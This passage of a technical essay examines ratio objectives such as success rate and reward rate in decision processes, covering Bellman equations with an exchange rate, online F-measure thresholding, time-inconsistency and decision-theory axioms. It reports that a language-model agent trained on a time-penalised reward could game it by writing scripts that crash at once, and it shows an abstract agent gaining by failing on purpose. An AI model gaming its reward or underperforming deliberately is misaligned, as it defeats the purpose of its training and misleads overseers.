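Once $\lambda$ is fixed, the objective is a sum, so the Bellman equation holds with $r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)$ in place of $r(s,a)$. The term $c(s,a)$ is the expected number of attempts that action $a$ adds in state $s$.

Suppose the agent has failed twice and now faces the choice. With the exchange rate $\lambda=2/3$, the long option is worth $8-10\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac43$ and the short one $1-\tfrac23=\tfrac13$. Subtracting $\tfrac43$ for the two failures gives 0 and −1, the scores of the two plans at the start, so the best continuation is now part of the best plan. The agent doesn't need its record to choose, so somebody else could take over at this point and carry out the original plan correctly, knowing only that each attempt subtracts 2/3 of a success from the score.

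Solving the problem again from the choice gives a different exchange rate. Without the two failures, the best attainable ratio is 1, from the short option. At $\lambda=1$, the short option scores $1-1=0$ and the long one scores $8-10=-2$, so the short option is better. Both calculations use the Bellman equation correctly and disagree only because they use different values of $\lambda$.

| Where the problem starts | Short option | Long option | Best ratio $\lambda^*$ |
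|---|---|---|---|
| Before both failures | 1/3 | 8/12 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| After the first failure | 1/2 | 8/11 | 8/11 ≈ 0.73 |
| At the choice | 1/1 | 8/10 | 1 |

Under forward-only evaluation, an agent that recalculates $\lambda$ at every step would still prefer the long option after one failure, because 0.73 is below 7/9. Its preference changes only at the choice, when $\lambda$ jumps to 1. Under whole-record evaluation, $\lambda$ stays at 2/3. The exchange rate depends on the whole problem, including its starting point, so the agent has to keep using the initial rate if it wants to follow its original plan.

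This dependence disappears if the process continues forever and the starting point has no lasting effect. Suppose the run restarts every time it ends, with two new failures before each choice. An agent that always takes the short option then has a long-run success rate of 1/3, and one that always takes the long option has 2/3. Starting at a choice doesn't change these rates, because the first, incomplete run becomes a negligible part of the record. The exchange rate is therefore 2/3 from every starting point, and the agent can keep using it indefinitely. Most learning algorithms for ratios are designed for processes that never end.

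### Using the running score as the price

An agent that doesn't know $\lambda^*$ can estimate it while acting. In the repeated run, one simple estimate is the success rate so far. This rate is zero at the first choice, so attempts carry no penalty and the agent takes the long option. At every later choice the rate is below 2/3, so the agent takes the long option again, and the rate approaches 2/3.

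Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2015), in *Online F-Measure Optimization*, turn this idea into an algorithm for classification. A classifier looks at items such as tweets and flags those it considers relevant. If relevant items are rare, a classifier that flags nothing makes few errors but is useless. The F-measure gives such a classifier a score of zero. It is defined as

$$\text{F-measure}=\frac{2\times\text{correct flags}}{\text{relevant items}+\text{flagged items}}.$$

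If $N$ is the number of correct flags and $D$ the sum in the denominator, the F-measure is $2N/D$. Flagging an item that has probability $p$ of being relevant adds $p$ to the expected $N$ and 1 to $D$, because relevant items count in $D$ whether or not the classifier flags them. At exchange rate $\lambda$, the classifier should therefore flag the item if $p > \lambda$. The best threshold is the best ratio $N/D$, written $\lambda^*$, which is half the best F-measure.

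Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derive this threshold for probabilities that match the actual frequencies. They also show that a classifier with no information about individual items should flag all of them. Suppose 1 percent of items are relevant and the classifier assigns every item a probability of 0.01. Flagging everything gives an F-measure of 0.02/1.01, or about 0.0198. Half of this is 0.0099, just below 0.01, so every item passes the threshold.

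In the online version, the classifier has to label each item before it learns the answer, and it can't change the label later. Busa-Fekete and colleagues set the threshold at half the running F-measure, that is, at the current $N/D$. With 30 correct flags, 50 relevant items and 50 flagged items so far, the running F-measure is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.3. A correct flag raises the threshold to 31/102, or about 0.304. A false flag or a missed relevant item lowers it to 30/101, or about 0.297. If an item adds $\Delta N$ and $\Delta D$ to the totals, the change is

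$$\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda_t=\frac{\Delta N-\lambda_t\,\Delta D}{D_{t+1}}.$$

The numerator is the item's priced sum at the current threshold. On average, this sum is positive when the threshold is below $\lambda^*$ and negative when the threshold is above it, so the threshold drifts toward $\lambda^*$. The steps get smaller as $D$ grows. This procedure is close to the Robbins-Monro algorithm, a standard way to find the root of a function when every measurement of it has random error.

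If the items are independent draws from one distribution and the classifier uses each item's true probability of being relevant, both the threshold and the running F-measure converge in probability to their best values. Busa-Fekete and colleagues extend the proof to learned probabilities whose average error shrinks fast enough, but they do not prove a convergence rate. The threshold depends on past results only because they are used to estimate $\lambda^*$. Once that estimate has settled, past results no longer affect the decision about the next item.

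Experiments on ten datasets with three kinds of classifier compared the online algorithm with the usual method, which reserves a fifth of the data for tuning the threshold. The F-measures differed significantly in only 7 of 30 cases, even though a difference of one standard deviation counted as significant. The online algorithm thus performed about as well in one pass through the data, without reserving any of it. Its running score usually approached the score on test data. The exceptions involved two kinds of classifier that tend to estimate probabilities poorly, which fits the theory, since the threshold is correct only when those estimates are good.

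### Learning the price and the values together

The F-measure problem involves no planning, because flagging one item doesn't affect which item comes next. In an MDP, the agent has to learn both the exchange rate $\lambda$ and the values of states, which are correct only for a given $\lambda$. The best $\lambda$ is in turn the ratio achieved by a policy that the agent finds using those values.

Ren and Krogh (2005), in *Markov decision Processes with fractional costs*, study decision processes with finitely many states and actions, where the objective is the ratio of two long-run averages. They assume ergodicity, so the averages don't depend on the starting state, and give algorithms based on policy iteration, value iteration, linear programming and Q-learning. Several applied papers instead use a Dinkelbach-style outer loop. In *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems* (2025), for example,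 a decision-maker solves a Bellman equation at a candidate reward rate, computes the rate of the resulting policy and repeats.

Solving the whole problem again for each exchange rate is slow when the agent has to learn from experience. In *Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Aware Markov Decision Processes*, Suttle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) propose two algorithms that maximize long-run average reward divided by long-run average cost without a model of the environment. The first is a form of Q-learning on two timescales, where one set of estimates changes so slowly that it stays almost constant while the other adjusts. They prove that this algorithm converges to the globally best solution with probability one when it keeps a separate table entry for every state and action. The second adjusts a policy using a learned value estimate, called the critic. It also converges with probability one when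 the critic is a linear function, but they don't claim that it reaches the global best.

Much of the recent work concerns semi-Markov decision processes, in which actions take different amounts of time. The denominator is then elapsed time, and the ratio is the reward rate. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) identifies estimating this rate as the key to learning without a model in such problems. It describes an earlier approach that, like the running score, compares each reward with what the agent would have earned in the same time at its long-run average rate so far. Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, prove that a Q-learning algorithm for these processes converges with probability one to solutions of the optimality equation. They also considerably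 widen the range of ways an agent can estimate the rate without losing this guarantee.

Some applications use discounted sums instead of the long-run average. *Fractional Deep Reinforcement Learning for Age-Minimal Mobile Edge Computing* (2023) minimizes how out of date the information in a network becomes, measured per unit of time. It applies Dinkelbach's method, then approximates the average with a discounted sum so that it can use standard deep learning algorithms. *Asynchronous Fractional Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Age-Minimal Mobile Edge Computing* (2024) also uses discounted sums, but for several agents. The ratio of two discounted sums generally depends on the starting state again, so a single exchange rate may not suit every state.

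### Charging a language model for its time

*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) applies the method to a language model that writes and improves machine learning scripts. Each script earns a reward $r$ for its performance and takes a time $\delta$ to run. Training usually ignores the time, but Tian and Yang reward the model with $r-\hat\lambda\delta$, where $\hat\lambda$ is an estimate of the reward rate. They calculate $\hat\lambda$ from scripts the model has already run, since fresh runs before every update would take too long.

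The guarantees are proved for a simpler problem, in which the agent's choices don't affect what it faces next and it knows the average reward and duration of every action. Each exact Dinkelbach update that starts below $\lambda^*$ then closes at least a fraction $\delta_{\min}/\delta_{\max}$ of the gap to $\lambda^*$, where $\delta_{\min}$ and $\delta_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest durations. If the slowest action takes twice as long as the fastest, each update at least halves the gap.

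With an inexact estimate, the guarantee depends heavily on how much the durations vary. If every new rate is within a factor of $1+\gamma$ of the correct one, the rates eventually lie between

$$\Big(1-\frac{\delta_{\max}}{\delta_{\min}}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\Big)\lambda^*\quad\text{and}\quad(1+\gamma)\lambda^*.$$

For $\gamma=0.1$ and durations that differ by a factor of two, the guarantee keeps the rate between 82 and 110 percent of $\lambda^*$. If the durations differ by a factor of 11, the lower limit is zero, so the guarantee gives almost no information about how low the rate can fall.

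In simulations of the simpler problem, Tian and Yang compare their method with a 2007 algorithm by György and colleagues. The older algorithm's expected loss relative to the best rate is guaranteed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. But it has to evaluate every fixed rule, and ten actions in each of six situations give a million rules. Tian and Yang's method lost about as much or less without this search. They had to tune the older algorithm's constants to make it work, because the values required by its proof were too large.

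They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on 22 tasks from MLE-Bench, a collection of machine learning competitions, and compared it with a model rewarded for performance alone. Given the same total time, the model penalized for the time it used scored 19.2 percent better on average, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. In one text classification task, its script trained a simple model in 5 seconds and reached an error of 0.469, while the comparison model's script took 13 seconds and reached 0.727. On a second benchmark, which requires training a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible, its final margin below this target was 85.7 percent larger than the comparison model's, though the difference in the loss itself was much smaller.

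These results show that penalizing time can be useful in practice, but they measure performance within a time budget, not the reward rate that the method is supposed to maximize. The proofs also don't cover these experiments, because the model builds on its own earlier scripts, so its choices affect what it faces next.

Tian and Yang also had to stop the model from gaining a small denominator by writing scripts that crash quickly. A script that crashes has a reward of zero, so subtracting its running time $\delta$ at the estimated exchange rate leaves $-\hat\lambda\delta$, which is highest when the script crashes immediately. At the exact rate $\lambda^*$, even the best policy averages zero after this subtraction, so crashing at once is nearly as good. If the estimate is too high, crashing at once is better than any genuine attempt can be on average. Tian and Yang's estimate tends to be high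 because they use the 95th percentile of the rates that are plausible under their statistical model. They therefore count every failed script as using the full time limit and give it a reward of −10.

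## Why a plan is abandoned after a chance event

An agent that maximizes the ratio of expectations, $E[N]/E[D]$, can abandon its plan after a chance event as simple as a coin toss, even if it remembers everything that has happened. In the earlier example with a good and a bad opening, the agent switched plans after the good opening because it no longer counted the bad one.

Suppose a run begins with a fair coin toss. If it lands heads, the agent attempts two tasks, fails both, and the run ends. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between the short option (1 success in 1 attempt) and the long option (8 successes in 10 attempts) from the earlier example.

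Before the toss, a plan to take the short option gives 0.5 expected successes from 1.5 expected attempts, a ratio of 1/3. A plan to take the long option gives 4 expected successes from 6 expected attempts, a ratio of 2/3, so the agent plans to take the long option. But if the coin lands tails, the agent compares 1 success in 1 attempt for the short option with 8 in 10 for the long option, and takes the short option.

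| Criterion | When the agent evaluates | Short option | Long option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of expectations | Before the toss | 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 | 4/6 = 2/3 |
| Ratio of expectations | After tails | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Expected ratio | Before the toss | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Expected ratio | After tails | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Giving the agent a better memory, for example by adding its record to the state, would not help. The agent has made no attempts when it chooses, so its record is empty, and evaluating the whole record gives the same answer as evaluating only future attempts.

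An agent that maximizes the expected ratio does not change its plan after the toss. Heads adds zero to the expected success rate of either plan, while tails adds half of 1.0 for the short option and half of 0.8 for the other. The agent therefore prefers the short option both before and after the toss.

### The branch that did not happen

The values of 1/3 and 2/3 also appeared in the example where the agent was certain to fail its first two tasks. This is because the ratio of expectations treats a branch that might happen much like a past that did. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent reaches the choice, and let the other branch have expected totals $(n_0,d_0)$. If the agent plans a continuation with totals $(n',d')$, the ratio at the start is

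$$\frac{(1-p)\,n_0+p\,n'}{(1-p)\,d_0+p\,d'}=\frac{k\,n_0+n'}{k\,d_0+d'},\qquad k=\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The right side is the success rate of an agent that reaches the choice with $k\,n_0$ successes in $k\,d_0$ attempts. With a fair coin, $k$ is 1, so the heads branch counts as two past failures.

The branch counts for less when heads is less likely. If heads has a probability of 10 percent, $k$ is 1/9 and the branch counts as about 0.22 failed attempts. The short option then gives a ratio of 82 percent and the long one 78 percent, so the agent plans to take the short option from the start and never switches. At a probability of 20 percent, the branch counts as half a failed attempt. The short option then gives 67 percent and the long one 76 percent, so the agent plans to take the long option and the reversal returns. The two options tie when the probability of heads is 1/8.

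Under whole-record evaluation, the agent's actual past results still count after the coin toss, but the two failures on the heads branch no longer count once the coin lands tails. If the agent recalculates the exchange rate $\lambda^*$ without those failures, it rises from 2/3 to 1.

### The independence axiom

The reversal violates the independence axiom of decision theory. If an agent prefers A to B, the axiom requires it to prefer a lottery between A and a third outcome C to the same lottery with B in place of A. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the axiom with two coins. One pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the other pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should choose the apple coin if both coins have the same chance of landing heads, whatever that chance is.

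In the example, the short option is the apple, the long option is the banana, and the pair of failures is the chocolate. The agent prefers the apple to the banana but chooses the banana coin.

Independence is one of the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theorem, and the only one that the ratio of expectations violates. The other three require that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences are transitive, and that if it ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The ratio satisfies these three because it assigns every lottery a number that varies continuously with the probabilities.

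The theorem shows that an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function if and only if it satisfies all four axioms. So no utility function on completed runs has an expected value that ranks every lottery as the ratio of expectations does. The sum $N-\lambda^*D$ picks the right plan for one problem, but it can't reproduce the whole ranking. At an exchange rate of 2/3, for instance, it puts 8 in 10 above 1 in 1, which has the higher ratio, even when these are the only two options and there is no toss.

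The expected ratio satisfies independence because it is the expected value of the utility $N/D$, so it never causes a reversal under whole-record evaluation. The two plans differ only after tails, so before the toss they are lotteries that share the heads branch. By independence, the agent must rank the plans before the toss in the same order as it ranks their continuations after tails.

### Weighted utility and betweenness

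Economists have studied criteria of this form as a description of how people choose. In the Allais paradox, many people violate independence in a consistent way. *A Unifying Approach to Axiomatic Non-expected Utility Theories* (Chew and Epstein, 1989) describes the paradox using 100 equally likely states. In 11 of them, a person can have either 1 million francs for certain or a gamble that pays nothing in one state and 5 million in the other ten. In the other 89 states, both choices pay the same amount. If that amount is 1 million, people tend to take the certain million, but if it is zero, they tend to take the gamble. Like the heads branch, the 89 states have the same outcome whatever the person chooses, yet that outcome affects the choice.

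Weighted utility was one response. HET Website's *Alternative Expected Utility* credits the idea to Chew and MacCrimmon in 1979, with further development by Chew and by Fishburn in 1983, and writes the value of a lottery as

$$U=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)}{\sum_i p_i\,v(x_i)},$$

where $x_i$ are the possible outcomes, $p_i$ their probabilities, and $u$ and $v$ two different utility functions. If an outcome is a completed run, $u$ its number of successes and $v$ its number of attempts, this is $E[N]/E[D]$.

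The name makes more sense if we write the same quantity as an average of each run's success rate, weighted by its number of attempts:

$$\frac{E[N]}{E[D]}=\frac{E\big[D\cdot\tfrac{N}{D}\big]}{E[D]}.$$

The run with two failures has a weight of 2. The short option has a weight of 1, so its perfect success rate gets only a third of the total weight in the average. The long option has a weight of 10, so its success rate gets five sixths.

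Chew (1983), in *A Generalization of the Quasilinear Mean with Applications*, applies the formula to lotteries, where it resolves the Allais paradox, and to the measurement of income inequality. In these economic models, an outcome is a single number, such as an amount of money, and its weight depends only on that number. For the success rate, an outcome has to be the pair $(N,D)$, because runs of 1 in 1 and 10 in 10 have the same rate but different weights.

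Weighted utility gives up independence but keeps a weaker property called betweenness, which means that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both or worse than both. The ratio of expectations has this property. If the agent faces lottery A with probability $\alpha$ and lottery B otherwise, the combined ratio is an average of the two separate ratios, with weights $\alpha E_A[D]$ and $(1-\alpha)E_B[D]$, so it lies between them. Because the weights depend on the denominators, mixing two options with the same lottery can reverse their ranking. Mixing with two failures lowers the short option from 1.0 to 1/3, but lowers the long one only from 0.8 to 2/3.

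Betweenness also has a geometric form. Each lottery over 0 in 2, 1 in 1 and 8 in 10 is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three certain outcomes. The lotteries with ratio $c$ lie on the straight line $E[N]-cE[D]=0$. For an expected utility maximizer, these lines of equally good lotteries would be parallel, but here their slope changes with $c$. Extended beyond the triangle, they all meet at one point, where the three "probabilities" would be 1/8, 1 and −1/8. Since no lottery has a negative probability, the lines never cross inside the triangle and the ranking has no contradictions.

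Betweenness allows the agent to plan backwards with a fixed exchange rate. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) studies agents whose choices in every decision tree maximize one ranking of lotteries over money. The paper proves that if this ranking is continuous and favors lotteries that shift probability to higher prizes, betweenness is equivalent to each of several other conditions, two of which matter here.

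One condition is that the agent can optimize each branch separately. In Gul and Lantto's example, a commuter has two optimal plans: to drive in rain and bike in sunshine, or to take the bus in rain and walk in sunshine. Under this condition, driving in rain and walking in sunshine must also be optimal. The other condition is that the agent behaves like an expected utility maximizer whose utility function may differ from one decision tree to the next. For the ratio of expectations, this function is $N-\lambda^*D$, with $\lambda^*$ taken from the whole tree.

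### A policy that is best from every history

If the agent never wants to leave its plan, the plan must be best at the start and remain best after anything that can happen. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) ask which goals allow such a plan. They are motivated by machine learning from human preferences, as in the training of language models, where people's judgments may not reflect any reward function. They therefore start from a ranking of probability distributions over complete histories instead of assuming rewards. Both the policy and what happens next may depend on everything that has happened so far.

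Under one definition, a policy is optimal if, from every history possible in the environment, no other policy leads to a better distribution over complete histories. A complete history includes the past, so a success rate is calculated over the whole record, including attempts already made.

Their main theorem needs two assumptions about the ranking. It must be a total preorder, which means that it can compare any two distributions and never runs in circles. It must also be consistent: if B is at least as good as A, then for every probability $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1 and every distribution C,

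$$\alpha B+(1-\alpha)C\quad\text{is at least as good as}\quad \alpha A+(1-\alpha)C.$$

Under these assumptions, some deterministic policy is optimal from every possible history. The agent can find it by working backwards. A policy is optimal if changing a single action, at any history, never improves it.

Consistency is weaker than independence because it allows mixing to turn a strict preference into a tie. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants above all to avoid some unacceptable event. It ranks every distribution in which the event is possible below every distribution in which it is not, and it compares risky distributions only by how likely the event is. If one safe distribution is better than another, mixing each with the same probability of the event makes them equally bad, but doesn't reverse their order. No reward function can express this goal, yet it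 has an optimal policy.

The ratio of expectations fails even this weaker test. Let A be 8 in 10, B be 1 in 1 and C be 0 in 2. B is better than A, but with $\alpha=1/2$ the mixture with B has a ratio of 1/3 and the mixture with A has 2/3. (Consistency implies betweenness, as one can see by choosing C equal to B, but the ratio shows that the reverse is false.)

Failing the test doesn't prove that an optimal policy is missing, since the theorem gives a sufficient condition. In the coin example, however, we can check every policy directly. A policy can only choose the probability $q$ with which the agent takes the long option after tails. This gives

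$$\frac{1+7q}{3+9q}\ \text{ before the toss}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1+7q}{1+9q}\ \text{ after tails.}$$

The first expression rises with $q$ and is highest at $q=1$, while the second falls with $q$ and is highest at $q=0$. No policy, even one that uses memory or randomization, is best at both moments.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove with an artificial example that a total preorder alone is not enough. In it, repeating one action is good if a particular opening is certain to have occurred and bad otherwise. The same problem arises with an everyday criterion, the success rate.

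### A sure alternative before the toss

The reversal can leave the agent worse off when it has a decision to make before the toss. Suppose it can decline the toss and instead take two tasks, of which it is certain to complete exactly one. The best it can do depends on whether it can rely on itself to follow its plan after the toss.

| Agent | Before the toss | After tails | Ratio of expectations at the start |
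|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | Accepts the toss | Takes the long option | 2/3 |
| Foresighted | Takes the sure alternative | Does not arise | 1/2 |
| Re-planning | Accepts the toss | Takes the short option | 1/3 |

The committed agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out. The foresighted agent knows that it would take the short option after tails, so it values the toss at 1/3 and prefers the sure 1/2. The re-planning agent expects to take the long option after tails, so it values the toss at 2/3 and accepts it, but switches to the short option if the toss lands tails.

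*Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, 2026) calls these agents pre-committed, sophisticated and naive. The distinction goes back to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), a study of people whose preference for present over future consumption changes over time. In Strotz's view, an agent that can't bind itself should choose the best plan among those it will actually follow.

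Gul and Lantto present a result of Peter Hammond's about consequentialism, the requirement that the best choice at a decision point be the same in every decision tree that contains it. If an agent meets this requirement and its choices in every tree also maximize one continuous ranking of lotteries that favors higher prizes, it must be an expected utility maximizer. An agent with a ratio objective therefore can't meet both conditions. The committed agent violates consequentialism because it takes the long option after the toss but would take the short one if it faced the same choice with no toss before it. The foresighted and re-planning agents always choose the short option at that point, but over the whole tree they get 1/2 and 1/3, respectively, when 2/3 was available.

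### Keeping to the plan

The argument for commitment is simplest when the agent faces the same problem many times. In 1,000 runs with 500 heads and 500 tails, the committed agent completes 4,000 of 6,000 tasks, while an agent that always switches after tails completes 500 of 1,500. Each switch raises the success rate within its run from 80 to 100 percent, but switching every time lowers the rate over all tasks from two thirds to one third. If the goal is the highest rate over all tasks, every switch is therefore a mistake.

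The situation can also force commitment. *Dynamic Approaches for Some Time Inconsistent Problems* (Karnam, Ma and Zhang, 2016) gives the example of an employer or other principal who can't change a contract once it has begun, so only the plan that is best at the start matters.

In the coin example, nothing forces the agent to take the long option. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can stick to a plan because it has adopted that plan, which he called resolute choice. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, instead argues that critics of agents that violate independence assume consequentialism without saying so, and that such agents have no reason to accept it. On his view, a risk that the agent has borne may still matter to what it does next, even if the risk did not materialize. For the success rate,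 this means that after tails the agent still counts the two failures it might have had.

Karnam and colleagues propose to write this into the later criterion. They work with a portfolio problem in which an investor trades expected wealth against its variance. The investor's later plans normally differ from the original one, but they agree with it if the weight on variance changes over time in the right way. The equivalent for the coin toss is to maximize

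$$\frac{E[N']}{E[D']+2}$$

after tails, where $N'$ and $D'$ are the successes and attempts still to come. The short option then scores 1/3 and the long one 2/3, exactly as before the toss. The drawback is that the correction must come from somewhere. In the portfolio example, Karnam and colleagues need the optimal plan to calculate it, which they consider undesirable. The same would happen here if the agent also had choices to make after heads, since the number to add would depend on what it had planned to do there.

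The main objection to commitment is that heads can no longer happen. If this is the agent's only run, a committed agent accepts a success rate of 80 percent instead of a certain 100 percent because of two failures that never took place. Another agent that starts at the choice, with the same options and the same empty record, takes the short option and has no reason to regret it. It is also unclear how far back the agent should look. The toss may itself have been one of several things that could have happened that morning, and if the agent counts the unrealized branch of the toss, it needs a reason to ignore the other things that could have happened. This problem does not arise with an expected sum, because unrealized branches do not affect the choice.

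Gul and Lantto narrow the disagreement somewhat by suggesting that a risk that did not materialize should affect later choices only if it has changed what the agent can obtain. Suppose the agent could have chosen some lottery at the start and considered it as good as anything else available. Later that lottery is still available, and there are no new options. The agent then has no reason to be disappointed or elated, so choosing that lottery should still be optimal. Gul and Lantto prove that this weaker form of consequentialism is also equivalent to betweenness, so the ratio of expectations is compatible with it. The coin toss is different because it does create new options. The agent could not have 1 in 1 or 8 in 10 for certain before the toss, and tails is good news because it makes both available.

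### Planning around the switch

A foresighted agent treats its future decisions as if other people would make them. A plan is an equilibrium if the agent never has a reason to depart from it, given what the agent will do later. Economists describe this as a game between the agent's successive selves.

With finitely many steps, the agent can calculate an equilibrium backwards. Suppose it already knows what it will do from step $t+1$ onward, and let $f_{t+1}(s)$ and $g_{t+1}(s)$ be the expected successes and attempts that result from state $s$. With $r(s,a)$ as the expected successes and $c(s,a)$ as the expected attempts that action $a$ adds, the totals for each action at step $t$ are

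$$f_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,f_{t+1}(s'),\qquad g_t(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,g_{t+1}(s').$$

The agent picks the action with the highest $f_t/g_t$ and passes both totals back to the previous step. Under whole-record evaluation, it compares $(n+f_t)/(d+g_t)$ instead, so the state must include the record. In the example, the agent passes back the pair (1, 1) from the choice after tails. Averaging this with (0, 2) gives (0.5, 1.5) for the toss, a ratio of 1/3, which is lower than the ratio of 1/2 from the sure alternative's (1, 2).

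This procedure finds a plan that the agent cannot improve by changing any single action, judged from the point where the agent takes that action. If the ranking is consistent, a theorem by Colaço Carr and colleagues guarantees that such a plan is optimal. With the ratio of expectations, the procedure finds a plan worth 1/2, although another plan is worth 2/3.

The advantage of an equilibrium is that the agent can trust itself to follow it without a contract or willpower, and its forecast of its own behavior is correct. But Karnam and colleagues point out that the game's initial value typically differs from that of the original problem, so the equilibrium does not really solve that problem.

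A foresighted agent may also do better with fewer options. Removing the short option in advance would make the toss worth 2/3 to it again. The agent may even have a reason to fail on purpose. Suppose it uses whole-record evaluation and can attempt an impossible task before the toss. It then reaches the choice with 0 successes in 1 attempt. The short option would bring its record to 1/2 and the long one to 8/11, so it takes the long option. Counting the deliberate failure, the plan gives 4 expected successes from 7 expected attempts, or 57 percent. The agent's best plan is therefore to fail on purpose first, because 57 percent is more than the sure alternative offers.

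Most recent work on equilibrium policies comes from mathematical finance and concerns decisions in continuous time. In this work, the agent considers departing from its plan only for a short interval, with all its later actions held fixed. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo list several reasons why an agent may disagree with its later self. Its discount rate may depend on when it does the evaluation. Its criterion may be a non-linear function of expected values, as with variance. Its preferences may also depend on its current state, for instance if it measures success against a reference point that moves with its wealth.

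The ratio of expectations belongs in the same category as variance because it divides one expected value by another. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo prove their results for preferences that depend on the current state, so their theorems don't directly cover ratios. For state-dependent preferences, they derive a recursive principle that is both necessary and sufficient for an equilibrium. Earlier work had mostly shown that a sufficiently smooth solution of certain equations yields an equilibrium.

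### Planning again at every step

The re-planning agent needs the least foresight. It takes whatever looks best now and ignores events that can no longer happen. Its last decision matches the one the foresighted agent would make in its place. Its mistake comes earlier, when it accepts the toss, wrongly assuming that it will take the long option.

The re-planning agent's behavior can even be right for a different criterion. An agent that maximizes the expected ratio values accepting the toss and then taking the short option at 0.5, the same as the sure alternative, so it could act exactly as the re-planning agent does without changing its mind. Under the ratio of expectations, though, this behavior yields 1/3, the worst of the three results, and the agent turned down a sure alternative worth 1/2.

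Re-planning can also leave an agent worse off whatever happens. *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* (Osogami and Morimura, 2015) shows this with a traveler going from A to C. The traveler can go through B or B′, each 10 minutes from A, and can also go from B′ to B in 5 minutes. Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and busy otherwise, and the traveler learns which on arriving at B or B′. The trip from B to C takes 50 minutes in normal traffic and 110 in busy traffic. The direct trip from B′ to C takes 60 minutes in normal traffic. In busy traffic, it takes 70 minutes with probability 0.8 and 150 otherwise.

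| Route | Minutes, normal | Minutes, busy | Mean | Variance | Mean of the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–C | 60 | 120 | 72.0 | 576 | 120 |
| A–B′–C | 70 | 80 or 160 | 75.2 | 313 | 96 |
| A–B′–B–C | 65 | 125 | 77.0 | 576 | 125 |
| A–B′, then through B only if traffic is normal | 65 | 80 or 160 | 71.2 | 359 | 96 |
| A–B′, then through B only if traffic is busy | 70 | 125 | 81.0 | 484 | 125 |

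The traveler wants the shortest mean time with a variance of at most 360. At the start, the best plan is to go to B′, then continue through B if traffic is normal and take the direct road if it is busy. But once the traveler reaches B′ and finds busy traffic, the direct road has a variance of more than 1,000, well above the limit. The detour through B takes exactly 115 minutes, so its variance is zero. A traveler who plans again at B′ therefore always takes the route A–B′–B–C, which is five minutes longer than A–B–C in either kind of traffic.

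The same thing happens if the traveler has no constraint and minimizes the mean of the worst 20 percent of travel times. At the start, going through B only in normal traffic is one of two best plans, with a value of 96. But once the traveler arrives at B′, the detour looks better in both kinds of traffic.

Neither of these criteria is a ratio, but a small change to the coin example shows that a ratio can do comparable damage. In the changed version, a second coin toss replaces the sure alternative and leads to 1 success in 3 attempts after heads and 1 in 1 after tails. Its ratio of expectations is 2/4, so the re-planning agent rejects it in favor of the original toss, which it values at 2/3. The agent then ends up with 0 in 2 after heads and 1 in 1 after tails. If both coins land the same way, the rejected toss would have given the same success rate after tails and a higher one after heads.

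## When a fixed rule from states to actions is enough

An agent that maximizes a ratio often needs no record of its past. In MDPs with finitely many states and actions, several common ratio criteria have an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, meaning that it assigns one fixed action to each state. Such a policy can still be time-inconsistent, because the best fixed rule may depend on where the process starts. In the coin-toss example, the best plan at the start is to take the long option after tails. This plan needs no memory, but the agent rejects it as soon as the coin lands tails. A plan avoids this kind of revision only if the same rule is best from every state the agent can reach.

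### Why one of the corners has the best ratio

The expected totals of a policy depend only on its occupancy measure $x$, the share of time it spends in each state-action pair. For discounted totals, the possible occupancy measures are the non-negative solutions of one equation per state,

$$\sum_a x(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a),$$

where $\mu(s')$ is the probability that the process starts in $s'$. The left side is the share of time in $s'$, and the right side counts the two ways of being there, which are starting there and arriving from some state.

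For long-run averages, $\gamma$ is 1, so the starting distribution drops out, and the entries of $x$ must add up to 1. Here the argument assumes that every policy gives the process a single recurrent class, which is a set of states that the process never leaves once it enters and in which it keeps returning to every state. In either case, history-dependent policies add no new occupancy measures, so the agent loses nothing by considering only stationary policies.

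With $c(s,a)$ as the expected number of attempts, the ratio of expectations is

$$\frac{N(x)}{D(x)}=\frac{\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,x(s,a)}{\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,x(s,a)},$$

one linear function divided by another. A mixture of two occupancy measures has a ratio between their two ratios, for the same reason that a mixture of two lotteries does. Along any straight line through the polytope of occupancy measures, the ratio therefore only rises, only falls or stays constant. From any point, the agent can follow a line in a direction in which the ratio doesn't fall until it reaches a face of the polytope, then do the same within that face, and so on until it reaches a corner. Each corner comes from a stationary deterministic policy, so some policy of this kind has the best ratio.

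The agent that can attempt or skip easy and hard tasks is a small example of this. Let $u$ be the share of steps on which it attempts an easy task and $v$ the share on which it attempts a hard one. Each can be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the possible pairs $(u, v)$ form a square.

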